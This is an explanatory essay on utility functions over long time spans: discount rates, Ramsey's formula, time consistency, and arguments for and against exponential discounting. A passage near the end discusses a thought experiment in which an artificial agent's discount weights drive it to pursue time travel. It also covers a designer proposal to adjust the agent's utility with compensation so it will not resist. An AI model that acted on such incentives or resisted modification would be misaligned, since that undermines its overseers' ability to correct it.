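# Caring about the distant future: utility over long time spans and the weight of near and far outcomes

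## What does it mean to have a utility function over centuries?

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Saving for old age is an everyday example. In other cases, such as storing nuclear waste, cutting carbon emissions or endowing a trust for people not yet born, the outcomes lie generations or centuries apart. Economists, moral philosophers and decision theorists usually describe the agent (whoever is choosing) by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Much of the dispute about the distant future concerns the form of that rule, especially how much weight it should give to later outcomes relative to earlier ones.

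The study of how people value the future began with much shorter spans. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 attributed differences in wealth among nations partly to differences in their willingness to save. Mathematical models came about a century later and mostly dealt with one person planning one life. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) ended his calculations at a finite date because he assumed people have only idle curiosity about what happens after several millennia. Someone who does care about those millennia can still use his methods, though some of their assumptions are harder to accept over centuries than over a lifetime.

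### Histories and expected utility

A history is a complete course of events, from start to end. Suppose a donor sets up a charitable trust in 2050. In the history Early, the trustees spend the whole fund in 2100 and add 10 units to the wellbeing of the people then alive. In the history Late, they let the fund grow, spend it in 2150 and add 14 units. Everything else is the same. Wellbeing means how well a life goes for the person living it, not how much money they have. A utility function over histories gives each history a single number. An agent that adds up wellbeing gives Early 10 and Late 14.

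The trustees can choose only an action, which makes some histories more probable than others. The usual way to compare actions is by expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each history by its probability and adds up the results. If waiting brings a 20% risk that the fund fails and adds nothing, the expected utility of waiting is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 0 = 11.2, which is still higher than the certain 10 from spending early. With a 30% risk it is 9.8, and the trustees should spend early. The calculation depends on the size of the gap between 10 and 14, so a ranking of histories is not enough.

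Computer scientists use the same construction for artificial agents. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that receives a reward at every step and chooses a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent might reach. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a weight that depends on when the agent receives it.

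### What "time-indexed" can mean

Confusion starts with those weights, because someone who calls a utility function "time-indexed" may mean any of three arrangements. To write them down, let u(h, t) be the momentary utility at date t in history h, and let τ (tau) be the date at which the agent makes the evaluation.

An agent with calendar weights attaches a weight c(t) to each date and keeps it there:

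U(h, τ) = Σ c(t) × u(h, t), summed over all dates t.

The evaluation date τ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the scores are the same whichever year the trustees calculate them. For example, if they give 2100 a weight of 0.5 and 2150 a weight of 0.4, Early scores 5 and Late scores 5.6.

An agent with delay weights attaches a weight d to the distance between an outcome and the moment of evaluation:

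U(h, τ) = Σ d(t − τ) × u(h, t).

Now suppose the weights depend on how far away an outcome is from the agent's current date. If d = 1/(1 + 0.01 × delay in years), an outcome 50 years away gets a weight of 0.67 and one 100 years away gets 0.5. In 2050, Early scores 6.7 and Late scores 7. By 2100, Early is immediate and scores 10, while Late scores 9.3.

The most general arrangement has no weights at all. At each moment τ the agent holds some ranking of whole histories, and the ranking at one moment may differ from the ranking at another in any way whatever:

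U(h, τ) = Fτ(h).

Perhaps the trustees of 2050 want above all for the fund to complete its hundredth year, so they rank Late first. Their successors in 2100 see no value in centenaries and rank Early first. This change need not come from any weight on dates or distances, because the two groups want different things from a history.

| | Early, judged in 2050 | Late, judged in 2050 | Early, judged in 2100 | Late, judged in 2100 |
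|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar weights | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Delay weights | 6.7 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Changing ranking of whole histories | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With these delay weights, the trustees' order of preference reverses between 2050 and 2100 even though they have learned nothing new. Only some delay weights produce such reversals.

Strotz begins with a person's ranking of whole consumption paths at a given moment, then narrows it to a weighted sum of momentary utilities. The discount weight depends on the distance from the moment of evaluation, and it is the only part of the sum that shifts as time passes. The calendar date enters separately, inside momentary utility. In his example, champagne on 26 September may get special weight because the day is a certain number of weeks away, or because it is his birthday. The weight changes as the day approaches in the first case but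 not in the second. He adds that theorists commonly overlook this difference because it has no consequences as long as the present date is fixed. That seems right, and it explains why the difference matters so much for long-lived agents, such as an institution that will reconsider its plans for 300 years, while a ministry that appraises a dam only once can ignore it.

An agent with constant tastes can value the same future event differently as it approaches. *Indexical utility* (Spohn 2024) distinguishes between the utility of getting something after a given delay and the utility of getting it on a fixed date. Suppose that on 1 November the prospect of $100 in a week has utility 10 for someone. On 2 November, "$100 in a week" still has utility 10, but $100 on 8 November is now only six days away. Its utility has risen to 11, although the person's attitude to delay hasn't changed. To value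 a payment on a fixed date, an agent unsure of today's date would have to average over the dates today might be.

Calendar weights raise the question of why anyone should care about a date as such. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that in the champagne case, if the birthday moved, the special weight would presumably move too. The weight that seemed to be on a date was therefore on an event. The 0.4 that the trustees gave to 2150 may likewise be a weight on something other than the date. The trustees need to explain what is different about 2150, and once they can, they could include that difference in the description of the history and drop the weight.

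As Lattimore and Hutter note, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so only the ratios between weights matter. By convention the present gets a weight of 1, and the weight of any other time on that scale is its discount factor. Trustees with calendar weights who reach 2100 can rescale 0.5 and 0.4 to 1 and 0.8 without changing any decision. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the discount factor falls.

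### The discounted-utility model

Most work on choice over time uses one special case, which the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937 in a five-page article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". With time divided into years, it is

U = Σ D(k) × u(c(k)), with D(k) = 1/(1 + δ)^k.

Here c(k) is what the agent consumes k years from now, u turns consumption into momentary utility, D(k) is the discount factor, and δ is the discount rate on utility. If u measures wellbeing, δ is the rate of pure time preference, which is the rate at which wellbeing itself gets less weight the later it comes. These delay weights shrink by the same proportion with each further year.

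The trust's choice then depends on δ. In 2050, at 1% a year, Early scores 10/1.01^50, or 6.1, and Late scores 14/1.01^100, or 5.2. At 0.5%, Late scores higher. The trustees are indifferent at about 0.68%, the rate at which 14 units shrink to 10 over the 50 years between the two dates. Changing δ by a few tenths of a percentage point can therefore reverse the choice, though it would hardly affect a decision about next year.

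Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson was trying to measure how much utility people get from income, not to found a theory of concern for the future. He brought in choices over time because they force people to compare differences in utility. Those differences matter because adding utilities across dates only makes sense if the numbers measure more than which outcome is better. Suppose one history has momentary utilities of 10 and 0 at two dates, and another has 6 and 6. The sums are 10 and 12, so the even history ranks higher. Squaring every number preserves the order at each date, but the sums become 100 and 72, so the uneven history now ranks higher. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this kind.

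Frederick and colleagues examine the parts of that supposition one at a time. One part is that momentary utilities add up, so the pattern of good and bad times doesn't matter in itself. Under this assumption, a steady life and a life of highs and lows are equally good if they have the same discounted total.

Another assumption is that momentary utilities do not depend on one another, so what someone gets out of an Italian dinner tonight cannot depend on whether they had Italian last night. Samuelson later conceded that yesterday's wine affects today's choice between wine and milk. Over centuries the dependence could be larger. People who grew up beside a river full of salmon may feel the loss of the salmon more than their great-grandchildren, who never saw them.

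The model also applies the same utility function u at all times. Frederick and colleagues remark that most economists would not defend this assumption in many situations, because tastes change, but often keep it for convenience. Applying it to the year 2400 assumes that people then will get the same utility from a given bundle of goods as people do today. The model also needs a single discount function for every kind of good, or there would be what Frederick and colleagues call a "banana time preference" and a "vacation time preference". The discount rate must also be the same for every year.

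These assumptions describe people fairly badly. Frederick and colleagues cite an experiment in which most subjects, offered otherwise identical jobs, preferred wages that rise over time to wages that are flat or fall, and another in which subjects strongly preferred discomfort that lessens. A positive discount rate implies the opposite preferences. These results don't refute adding up utility over time as such, because someone who gave later years more weight than earlier ones could have the same preferences. They are also weak evidence about centuries, because they concern salaries and discomfort within one life. Still, the people who make such choices do not regard them as mistakes, which makes it hard to treat the model as a standard that everyone accepts but fails to meet.

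### Ranking whole histories

The alternative, which is more basic, is to drop the sum and rank histories directly. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from a utility function for an entire consumption programme over an infinite future and asked which postulates about it lead to impatience. As Spohn explains, Koopmans needed an extra postulate, independence between periods, to get a sum, and another, that the passage of time doesn't affect preferences, to make the discount rate constant. Someone who rejects the independence postulate still has a utility function over histories, but it isn't a sum.

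An agent might reject additivity across time if it values completing a project that spans centuries. Consider a survey of the night sky that takes two centuries, with half the work in each. Suppose the agent values a complete record for its own sake, and that wellbeing is the same whatever happens. The agent assigns a utility of 0 to the history with no survey, 1 to each history in which only one half is completed, and 10 to the history in which both are. No choice of weights on the two centuries can reproduce these numbers, because the value of completion depends on the history as a whole. If utility were additive, the utilities of the full survey and no survey would have the same sum as the utilities of the two half-finished surveys, but the first sum is 10 and the second is 2.

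Order can matter in the same way. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes a diner who prefers the sequence fish-vegetables-fish to vegetables-fish-vegetables, but who never wants fish twice in a row. If a fish dinner is added to the start of both sequences, the preference reverses. The diner would enjoy the second fish as much as the first but objects to the pattern, which does not look irrational.

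A defender of sums can partly answer this by including some of the past in the description of each moment. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a consumer who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes repetition. They attach the reward to the step from one evening to the next, so that a second pizza in a row earns less than the first. One could treat the sky survey the same way and credit all the value of completing it to the moment of the last observation. But the more of the past each moment's description includes, the less its value reflects how things are going at that moment, and the closer the sum comes to a ranking of whole histories.

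Summing utility raises a separate problem when histories differ in length. The blog post *Aggregating utility across time* illustrates it by comparing a short life, with a single stage of utility 10, to a long one with eleven stages of utility 1. The totals are 10 and 11, so the long, barely tolerable life ranks higher. Subtracting 2 from every stage, which decision theorists usually treat as a harmless change of scale, makes the totals 8 and −11 and reverses the ranking. The change would be harmless if all histories had the same length, because every total would shift by the same amount. When lengths differ, the ranking can depend on where zero is set. Anyone who adds up wellbeing across histories in which humanity lasts for different lengths of time therefore has to say what level of wellbeing counts as zero.

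Averaging avoids this problem but creates a worse one. It ranks a long life at −10 throughout above a short one at −11. It also ranks six stages at 10 followed by one miserable stage at −5 (average 7.9) above the same six stages followed by three modestly good stages at 3 (average 7.7).

People still add up utility across times partly because a ranking of whole histories, on its own, offers so little guidance. It is compatible with almost any preference, and it leaves open which moment's ranking the agent should act on. There is also a practical reason, which Greaves gives in *Discounting for climate change*. Analysts typically lack the information across times that a non-additive function would require. That is a good reason to use sums when estimating the effects of a carbon tax, but not to believe that patterns over time never matter.

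### Discounting goods and discounting wellbeing

Economists who add up utility over time also tend to speak of "the" discount rate, but there are two, one for goods and one for well-being. A dollar's worth of goods in a century may deserve less weight than a dollar's worth today, even if we care just as much about later people, because they may be richer and so benefit less from it.

To keep the two apart, Greaves starts from a project that costs some amount of consumption now and yields one extra unit of consumption at a later time t. The largest cost worth paying is the discount factor for consumption, R(t). If its yearly rate of decline is a constant r, then R(t) = e^(−rt). Now suppose society wants the greatest total of wellbeing over time, with wellbeing at t multiplied by a discount factor of its own, which falls at the rate δ. The extra unit of goods at t is worth that factor times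 the wellbeing it produces there. So its value can fall for two reasons, and the yearly rates add:

r = δ + ηg.

This is Ramsey's formula, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. As before, δ is pure time preference, and g is the yearly percentage growth in average consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, an extra unit of goods adds η per cent less to their wellbeing. Formally, η = −c × u″(c)/u′(c), where c is consumption, u′ is the wellbeing from a little more consumption, and u″ is the rate at which u′ changes as consumption rises.

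If δ = 0, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, then r = 0 + 1.5 × 2% = 3%. Over a century the discount factor for goods is e^(−3), about 0.05, so it is worth giving up at most a twentieth of a unit now for a whole unit then. We can check this without the formula, since a century of 2% growth makes people about 7.4 times as rich, and 7.4 to the power −1.5 is also about 0.05. But because δ = 0, a year of wellbeing a century from now counts exactly as much as a year today.

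With δ = 3% and no growth, r is also 3%, and a cost-benefit analysis of a sea wall would give the same result. The ethics would be very different, because a headache a century from now would count for a twentieth of a headache today. Whether δ should be above zero is a moral question, whereas g is something we can only observe or forecast, and it can be positive or negative. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year while δ = 0 and η = 1.5, then r is −1.5%, and a unit of goods in a century should count about four and a half times as much as a unit now.

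Splitting the rate in this way also shows why people disagree about it. Greaves traces the dispute between Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics and the economist William Nordhaus, over how much climate action is worth its cost, almost entirely to their discount rates of 1.4% and 5%. In the figures she tabulates, Stern has δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, and Nordhaus has δ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%. Their disagreement over how much future people's welfare matters, the pure time preference δ, accounts for only 0.9 points of the 3.6-point gap. The other 2.7 points come from how much richer they expect later people to be (g) and how quickly they think extra consumption loses value as people get richer (η).

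The formula holds for small projects, and in its standard form it treats everyone alive at a given time as equally well off. That simplification matters in the worked case, because the weight of a twentieth is right only if the extra unit goes to someone 7.4 times as rich as the average person today. If it goes to someone in the next century who is no better off than today's average person, it does as much good as it would now, and with δ = 0 it should get full weight.

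## Will an agent still endorse its long-term plan later?

Many people will have the chance to abandon a plan that spans centuries. Some may have good reasons, because they know things that its makers did not. But a plan can also fail without any new information, as with the trustees whose delay weights favoured waiting in 2050 and spending in 2100. An agent's preferences are time-consistent if, when it learns nothing new, it will still prefer tomorrow the plan it prefers today. Strotz proved in 1955 that only exponential delay weights, the constant-rate kind in Samuelson's model, guarantee this.

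### How delay weights reverse a preference

Suppose a trust can add 10 units of wellbeing by spending its fund 10 centuries from now, or 15 units by waiting until century 12. The trustees weight every outcome by 1/(1 + delay in centuries). Today, spending in century 10 scores 10/11, or 0.91, and waiting scores 15/13, or 1.15, so they plan to wait. In century 7 both options score 2.5, and after that the trustees prefer to spend in century 10. When century 10 arrives, spending immediately scores 10, while waiting two more centuries scores 15/3, or 5.

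The trustees reverse themselves because the relative weight of the two centuries changes as time passes. Seen from today, a unit of wellbeing in century 10 counts 1.18 times as much as a unit in century 12. Seen from century 10, it counts three times as much. Waiting yields 1.5 times as much wellbeing, so the trustees prefer to wait when they decide today but not when they decide in century 10. The same reversal would occur whenever the later payoff is between 1.18 and 3 times as large as the earlier one.

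With exponential weights, the ratio between the weights of any two centuries stays fixed. If the weight falls by a tenth each century, a unit in century 10 always counts 1.23 times as much as one in century 12, so the trustees prefer to wait no matter when they do the calculation. If it falls by a fifth, the ratio is 1.56 and they always prefer to spend.

Only exponential delay weights keep the ratio between two outcomes' weights the same as time passes. Outcomes one and two centuries away today will be zero and one century away a century from now. For the ratio between their weights to stay the same, the weight must fall by the same factor between delays of one and two centuries as between delays of zero and one. The same argument applies to each later century, so the weights must be exponential. This includes a factor of 1, which means no discounting.

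The trustees could use the curve 1/(1 + delay) without reversing their plan. They would apply it once, today, and permanently fix the resulting weights at 1/11 for century 10 and 1/13 for century 12. In century 10 they would still score spending at 0.91 and waiting at 1.15, so they would keep to the plan. Reversals come from recalculating the weights as time passes, with delay measured from the new present.

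### The general test for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter turn this observation into a complete test. They let the agent use a different list of weights at every moment. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, at moment k, gives to date t. Its preferences are time-consistent in every possible environment exactly when there is a constant α(k) for each k such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t), for every date t from k onwards.

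The weights the agent uses at different moments must be proportional to one another on all the dates that remain. Proportional weights are sufficient because rescaling the weights doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. They are also necessary. If the ratio of the agent's weights on two future dates changes over time, then two rewards on those dates that balance exactly under the present weights will not balance under the later ones. A slight change to one reward can then make the agent prefer one of them now and the other later.

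It follows that every time-consistent weighting is a set of calendar weights, apart from rescaling. Exponential weights are special only because they are delay weights and calendar weights at once. Here is how the test sorts the weightings that Lattimore and Hutter list as examples:

| Weight given at moment k to date t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|
| 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No |
| 1 up to a fixed final date, then 0 | Yes |
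| 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), with κ above 0 | No |
| γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| 1 for every date | Yes |

The moving horizon in the top row can do the most damage. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that can collect only one reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one, so at the first step it waits for the 2/3. At the second step its horizon includes the 3/4, so it waits again. It does the same at every later step and never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.9 per step waits twice and then takes the 3/4. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter note that they seldom have serious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

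Small departures from proportionality do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as regret, which is the value the agent loses by re-planning at every step instead of keeping to its first plan, judged by the first moment's weights. They measure how far the weights of two moments differ by adding up the differences on all remaining dates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret up to some cut-off date is at most the sum of these differences between successive moments, plus the difference between the first moment and the cut-off. Anything the first plan would have earned after the cut-off is added to this limit. Because the limit depends on the size of the differences, rounding errors in exponential weights can't ruin a plan.

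But the bound grows with the number of steps, so it can become large over centuries. If the weights the agent uses at any two moments differ by 0.001 in total, the bound after a thousand steps is about 1, the largest reward the agent could receive in one step at full weight. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case where the loss comes close to the bound. An institution whose weights change imperceptibly from year to year may therefore still move far from its founding plan.

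### What an inconsistent agent can do about it

An agent that knows its weights will shift can at least plan around the shift. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as separate players in a game, each choosing one action by its own weights. In their example, the agent can take an immediate reward of 4, which it values at 8, or take a smaller reward and continue, hoping for a sequence it values at 9. But its next self will prefer a different sequence, which the present self values at only 5. An agent that ignores this will continue and end up with the sequence it values at 5, while one that reasons backwards from its next self's choice will take the immediate reward of 4.

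Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a plan that no later self has reason to depart from. There may be more than one such plan, and they may differ in value. The agent that waits forever has two, one to collect at the first odd-numbered step and the other to collect at the first even-numbered step. The first self prefers the even-numbered plan, which yields 2/3 instead of 1/2, but the theory doesn't ensure that every later self will expect that plan.

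An agent that could rewrite its own weights would have a simpler remedy. In century 0, the trustees value the outcome they expect at 0.91 if they leave the choice to their successors and at 1.15 if they can bind their successors to wait, so binding them is worth 0.24. The same reasoning applies to every other future choice on which the trustees and their successors would disagree. To the trustees in century 0, the best successors would be ones who keep giving each date the weight it has now. So an agent with inconsistent delay weights has a reason to turn them into calendar weights, fixed at the moment when it gains the power to do so.

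The resulting agent is consistent, but its preferences depend on when its weights happened to be frozen. Trustees who gained this power in century 8 would score spending at 3.3 and waiting at 3, so they would bind their successors to spend. Freezing also makes the agent more patient later. In century 10, weights frozen in century 0 fall by only 8% over the next hundred years, whereas sliding weights would fall by half.

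The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an agent must fight its later selves if it can neither rewrite itself nor permanently bind its successors. For example, the trustees of century 0 might pay lawyers to lock the fund until century 12, and those of century 8 might pay other lawyers to unlock it, leaving the fund as it was at the start except for two sets of legal fees.

But people with different goals don't have to fight. They can strike bargains, or make commitments that a third party enforces. Early trustees might agree to save more on condition that later ones leave part of the fund until century 12. And if the early trustees foresee that their successors will undo the lock, they have no reason to pay for it, so the fees for locking the fund and for undoing the lock are both paid only if somebody fails to look ahead. Bargaining across centuries is still harder than bargaining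 between neighbours, because dead trustees cannot withhold their savings from successors who break the agreement. The deal therefore depends on a court or some other institution that outlasts them.

### Combining aims that look different distances ahead

Exponential weights don't protect an agent with several aims if it discounts them at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two aims, work and play. At each step the agent chooses one of them. Playing is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per step, because the pleasure of play is mostly about today. Working is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

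| Plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays, intending to work from the next step onwards. At the next step it faces the same table, with the same best plan, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans, even though each aim on its own is time-consistent.

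Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He assumes that each aim, and the agent as a whole, maximises expected utility and is time-consistent. He also assumes that if every aim is indifferent between two prospects, so is the whole agent. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's overall value is a weighted sum of the values of its aims. If those weights stay fixed, the agent can be time-consistent only if it has the same discount factor as every aim with nonzero weight, which is impossible when those aims have different discount factors.

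The agent can keep to its plan if the weights on its aims depend on what has already happened. After each step, it multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's own discount factor. After one step, playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned and never stops. In effect, it has given each aim its own calendar weights, counted from the first step.

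Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, finds that the same rule applies to groups whose members discount at different constant rates. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv had shown that if the members' weights are fixed, a group that respects unanimous preferences must either follow one member alone or be time-inconsistent. Alcalá lets the weights change and shows that when members share consumption efficiently over time, each member's weight shifts in proportion to that member's discount factor. The group can then be consistent, although its discount rate is not constant.

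The drawback is that the most patient member gradually comes to dominate the group's decisions. If two members start with equal weight and discount at 1% and 2% a year, the first will have about 19 times the weight of the second after three centuries. Keeping each member's say equal means giving up some consistency.

Pitis similarly objects that consistency over long spans gives the first generation control over all the others. He sees no reason why people now should have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. His compromise, "historical discounting", mixes a little of the current generation's weights into the inherited ones at every step. He tries it on a version of the work-and-play case in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. If the agent keeps the inherited weights entirely, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first step's weights.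 If it mixes in 2% of fresh weights each step, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth 3.198 by the first step's weights, so later generations get a say and the first loses almost nothing. With an even mixture, the first generation's value falls to 2.932. One example can't show that the loss is always so small, but the reason it is small here applies widely. An agent that discounts cares little about what happens many steps later, so it loses little by leaving those steps to others.

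### Does rationality require exponential weights?

In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Callender argues that Strotz's theorem proves much less than many economists think. They treat it as proof that exponential discounting is the only rational kind. His case relies on three conditions that the economist Yoram Halevy separated. Stationarity requires that, at a single moment of evaluation, adding the same delay to two options does not change which one the agent prefers. Consistency requires that the preference between two dated outcomes stays the same as the moment of evaluation moves. Invariance requires that a preference stays the same when the moment of evaluation and both outcomes move by the same amount, so that the calendar date makes no difference. Any two of these conditions imply the third.

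In this vocabulary, delay weights satisfy Invariance and calendar weights satisfy Consistency. Exponential weights satisfy both, and therefore Stationarity too. Someone who prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, violates Stationarity. They hold both preferences at the same moment, so they have not reversed either one. If they still choose to wait when the year is up, they satisfy Consistency but violate Invariance. Callender cites a field study in rural Nigeria that tested people at two times and found more violations of Invariance than of Consistency or Stationarity.

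Anyone who argues that rationality requires exponential weights therefore has to defend both Consistency and Invariance. Callender makes the best case he can for them before attacking it. The argument for Consistency is that an agent without it can be exploited, since a trader who knows when the agent will change its mind can charge it for switching back and forth. The argument for Invariance is that position in time alone is an arbitrary reason to care more or less about something.

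Callender replies to the exploitation argument that the trader needs to know exactly when the agent will switch and at what price, and that few people ever meet such a trader. Someone whose weights over three periods are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 discounts exponentially, while someone whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24 does not, but the second person may never be offered a bet that exploits the 0.01 difference. This reply is persuasive about private individuals, who are his declared subject, but less so about institutions that publish their weights.

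The British government is one of these. It discounts at 3.5% a year for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that, according to *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026). Suppose each rate applies to the years within its band, and the government must choose between a benefit of £100 million in 100 years and one of £130 million in 110 years. Today the later benefit is worth more, because discounting it at 2.5% for ten years makes it equivalent to £102 million in year 100. But we can already predict that officials in year 100, if they use the same schedule, will discount those ten years at 3.5%, value the later benefit at £92 million and take the £100 million.

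Callender's other objection to Consistency is that people change. They learn, forget and acquire new tastes, and a man who bought an orange car because he had wanted one ten years earlier would seem odd rather than rational. The objection should be stronger over centuries, since the later decision-makers are different people. Webb partly answers it by modelling an institution that keeps one schedule of delay weights while its decision-makers' tastes change. He separates what counts as an improvement from when an improvement counts most, and proves that if the institution's answers about timing stay consistent over time, its discount rate must be constant, however its tastes change. Changing tastes therefore do not by themselves undermine the case for exponential weights, but a successor with the same discount rate and different values may still abandon the plan.

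Callender argues against Invariance that nobody can separate time from what comes with it. People age and expect to die, and both are good reasons to treat some dates differently from others. He thinks a world in which time passed without such effects would be so unlike ours that we could learn little about how to discount here from the preferences people ought to have there. This argument also seems most convincing for a single human life. A foundation or a state has no known lifespan, and it can count any difference between centuries as part of the outcomes instead of the weights, as the trustees could with 2150.

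*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recommends much the same move while giving a newer argument for exponential weights. It divides temporal neutrality, the view that when something happens does not matter in itself, into two claims. The first is that it should make no difference whether an event is past, present or future, which yields Consistency. The second is that an event's date should make no difference, which yields Invariance. Consistency and Invariance together imply exponential weights, without any appeal to exploitation.

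The argument is valid, but its conclusion fits poorly with the neutrality it starts from. An agent can satisfy both halves of neutrality and still discount at 50% a year, because neither half forbids caring about how far apart in time two outcomes are. The *Derivation* acknowledges this and formulates a stricter neutrality that also disregards the time between outcomes, which permits only a discount rate of zero. Someone who accepts both halves because timing seems irrelevant would need a special reason not to accept the stricter version.

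Consistency also doesn't limit the discount rate. Callender points out that an exponential discounter may care about almost nothing beyond the present and stick to a plan that leads to ruin. Rationality may require a long-lived agent to avoid predictable reversals, especially when others can foresee them. That is a reason to use weights fixed to calendar dates, but exponential weights are only one way to do so.

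### Exponential weights and the past

Oddly, fixed exponential weights make the past count for more than the present, and the distant past for more than the recent past, because each year counts for less than the year before it. Normally this makes no difference. Lattimore and Hutter remark that the weights on past dates play no part in any of their results, because no action can change the rewards received then.

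An agent that discounts from a fixed starting date gives earlier years more weight than later ones. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, has argued that this matters as soon as the agent assigns any probability to time travel. Stuart Armstrong works through a version in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*. Suppose an artificial agent discounts at 10% a year and gives time travel a 0.1% chance of being possible. After about 70 years, the current year has only about a thousandth of the weight of the year in which the agent started. From then on, its best option is to look for a way back to that first year and do everything there. The agent is consistent, because from the start it wants its later self to search. If its weights also extend to dates before it existed, it should begin searching at once, because at 10% a year a date a thousand years ago has about 10^41 times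 the weight of the present.

Several readers objected to the argument in comments on Armstrong's post. One thought 0.1% was hundreds of orders of magnitude too high. But at 10% a year, lowering the probability by 100 orders of magnitude delays the search by only about 2,400 years. Another made the better point that what matters is the chance that another hour of research would bring time travel about, not the chance that time travel is possible. That chance may be zero, or the agent may raise it more by first growing richer and better informed. Even so, an agent whose weights multiply without limit into the past needs to be extraordinarily sure that research is useless before it can do anything else.

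Armstrong proposes to fix this by regularly adjusting the agent's utility function. Each time, its designers would cut the weights off at the present, replace those on the past with much smaller ones, and compensate the agent in utility so that it has no reason to resist. He concedes that the agent might still build helpers to research time travel and bring resources back to the present day, and suggests capping utility at any one time to reduce the incentive to do this.

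Callender's discussion of regret illustrates a problem with the cut-off. He imagines someone with a steep exponential discount rate who spends a fortune on one wild weekend and wakes on Monday to unpaid bills. If the person still gave the weekend's pleasures their original weight, the plan would look as good as it did on Friday. But because those pleasures are over, they count for little against the bills, and the person wishes they had chosen differently.

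## How much of the far future survives a constant discount rate?

An agent with a constant discount rate will stick to a plan for the distant future, but it may see little point in making one. Over centuries, even a small yearly fall in the discount factor compounds into a very large one. These are the factors from Samuelson's formula:

| Yearly rate | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
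|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 6 × 10^-44 |
| 5% | 0.008 | 3 × 10^-11 | 6 × 10^-22 | 1 × 10^-212 |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, giving one unit of wellbeing to each of ten billion people 500 years from now counts for about as much as giving a quarter of a unit to one person today. At 0.1%, it counts for about as much as giving six billion units today.

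Suppose the world produces the same amount of wellbeing every year, forever. The share of the discounted total that comes from a given year onward equals that year's discount factor. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the first century contains 63% of the value of this endless history, and all of it is worth only as much as 101 years at today's weight. At 5% it is worth 21 years, and at 0.1% about a thousand.

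In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed such figures in terms of people. He calculated that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, sparing one person torture today would justify letting 168 people be tortured in a hundred years, or a googol people (10^100) in 4,490 years. A civilisation filling the Milky Way 100,000 years from now would get a weight of 10^-2,227 relative to our planet today. He also calculated that someone who discounts at this rate should be willing to burn 1,226,786,652 people alive in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

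Yudkowsky takes 5% off the weight each year. Dividing by 1.05 each year, as in the table, would give 132 people after a century, a small difference. More importantly, he applies the 5% to wellbeing itself, having set aside inflation, returns on other investments and the risk of catastrophe. Nordhaus also discounts at 5%, but only one percentage point of that is pure time preference. At 1%, one person today would count for fewer than three in a century, and the ratio would take about 23,000 years to reach a googol. So a lower rate delays the absurd ratios but doesn't prevent them. The Bruno example also assumes that the weights extend into the past. An agent that discounts only the future can reject that assumption, but it must still accept that someone in 1600 with the same preference would have sacrificed more than a billion of us for Bruno.

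Discounting shrinks sums of money just as fast. Sunstein and Rowell (2007) calculate that if a life is worth $8 million, then at 10% a year, saving a life 100 years from now justifies spending only $581 today. One possible defence of this figure is that $581 invested at 10% would grow to $8 million by then. This defence doesn't carry over to Yudkowsky's case, because nobody can invest a year free of torture to get 168 such years a century later.

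### Can expansion into space keep up?

PhilGoetz (2011), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in *Rationalists don't care about the future* that a growing civilisation can't make up for the shrinking weights, because the speed of light limits how fast it can acquire resources.

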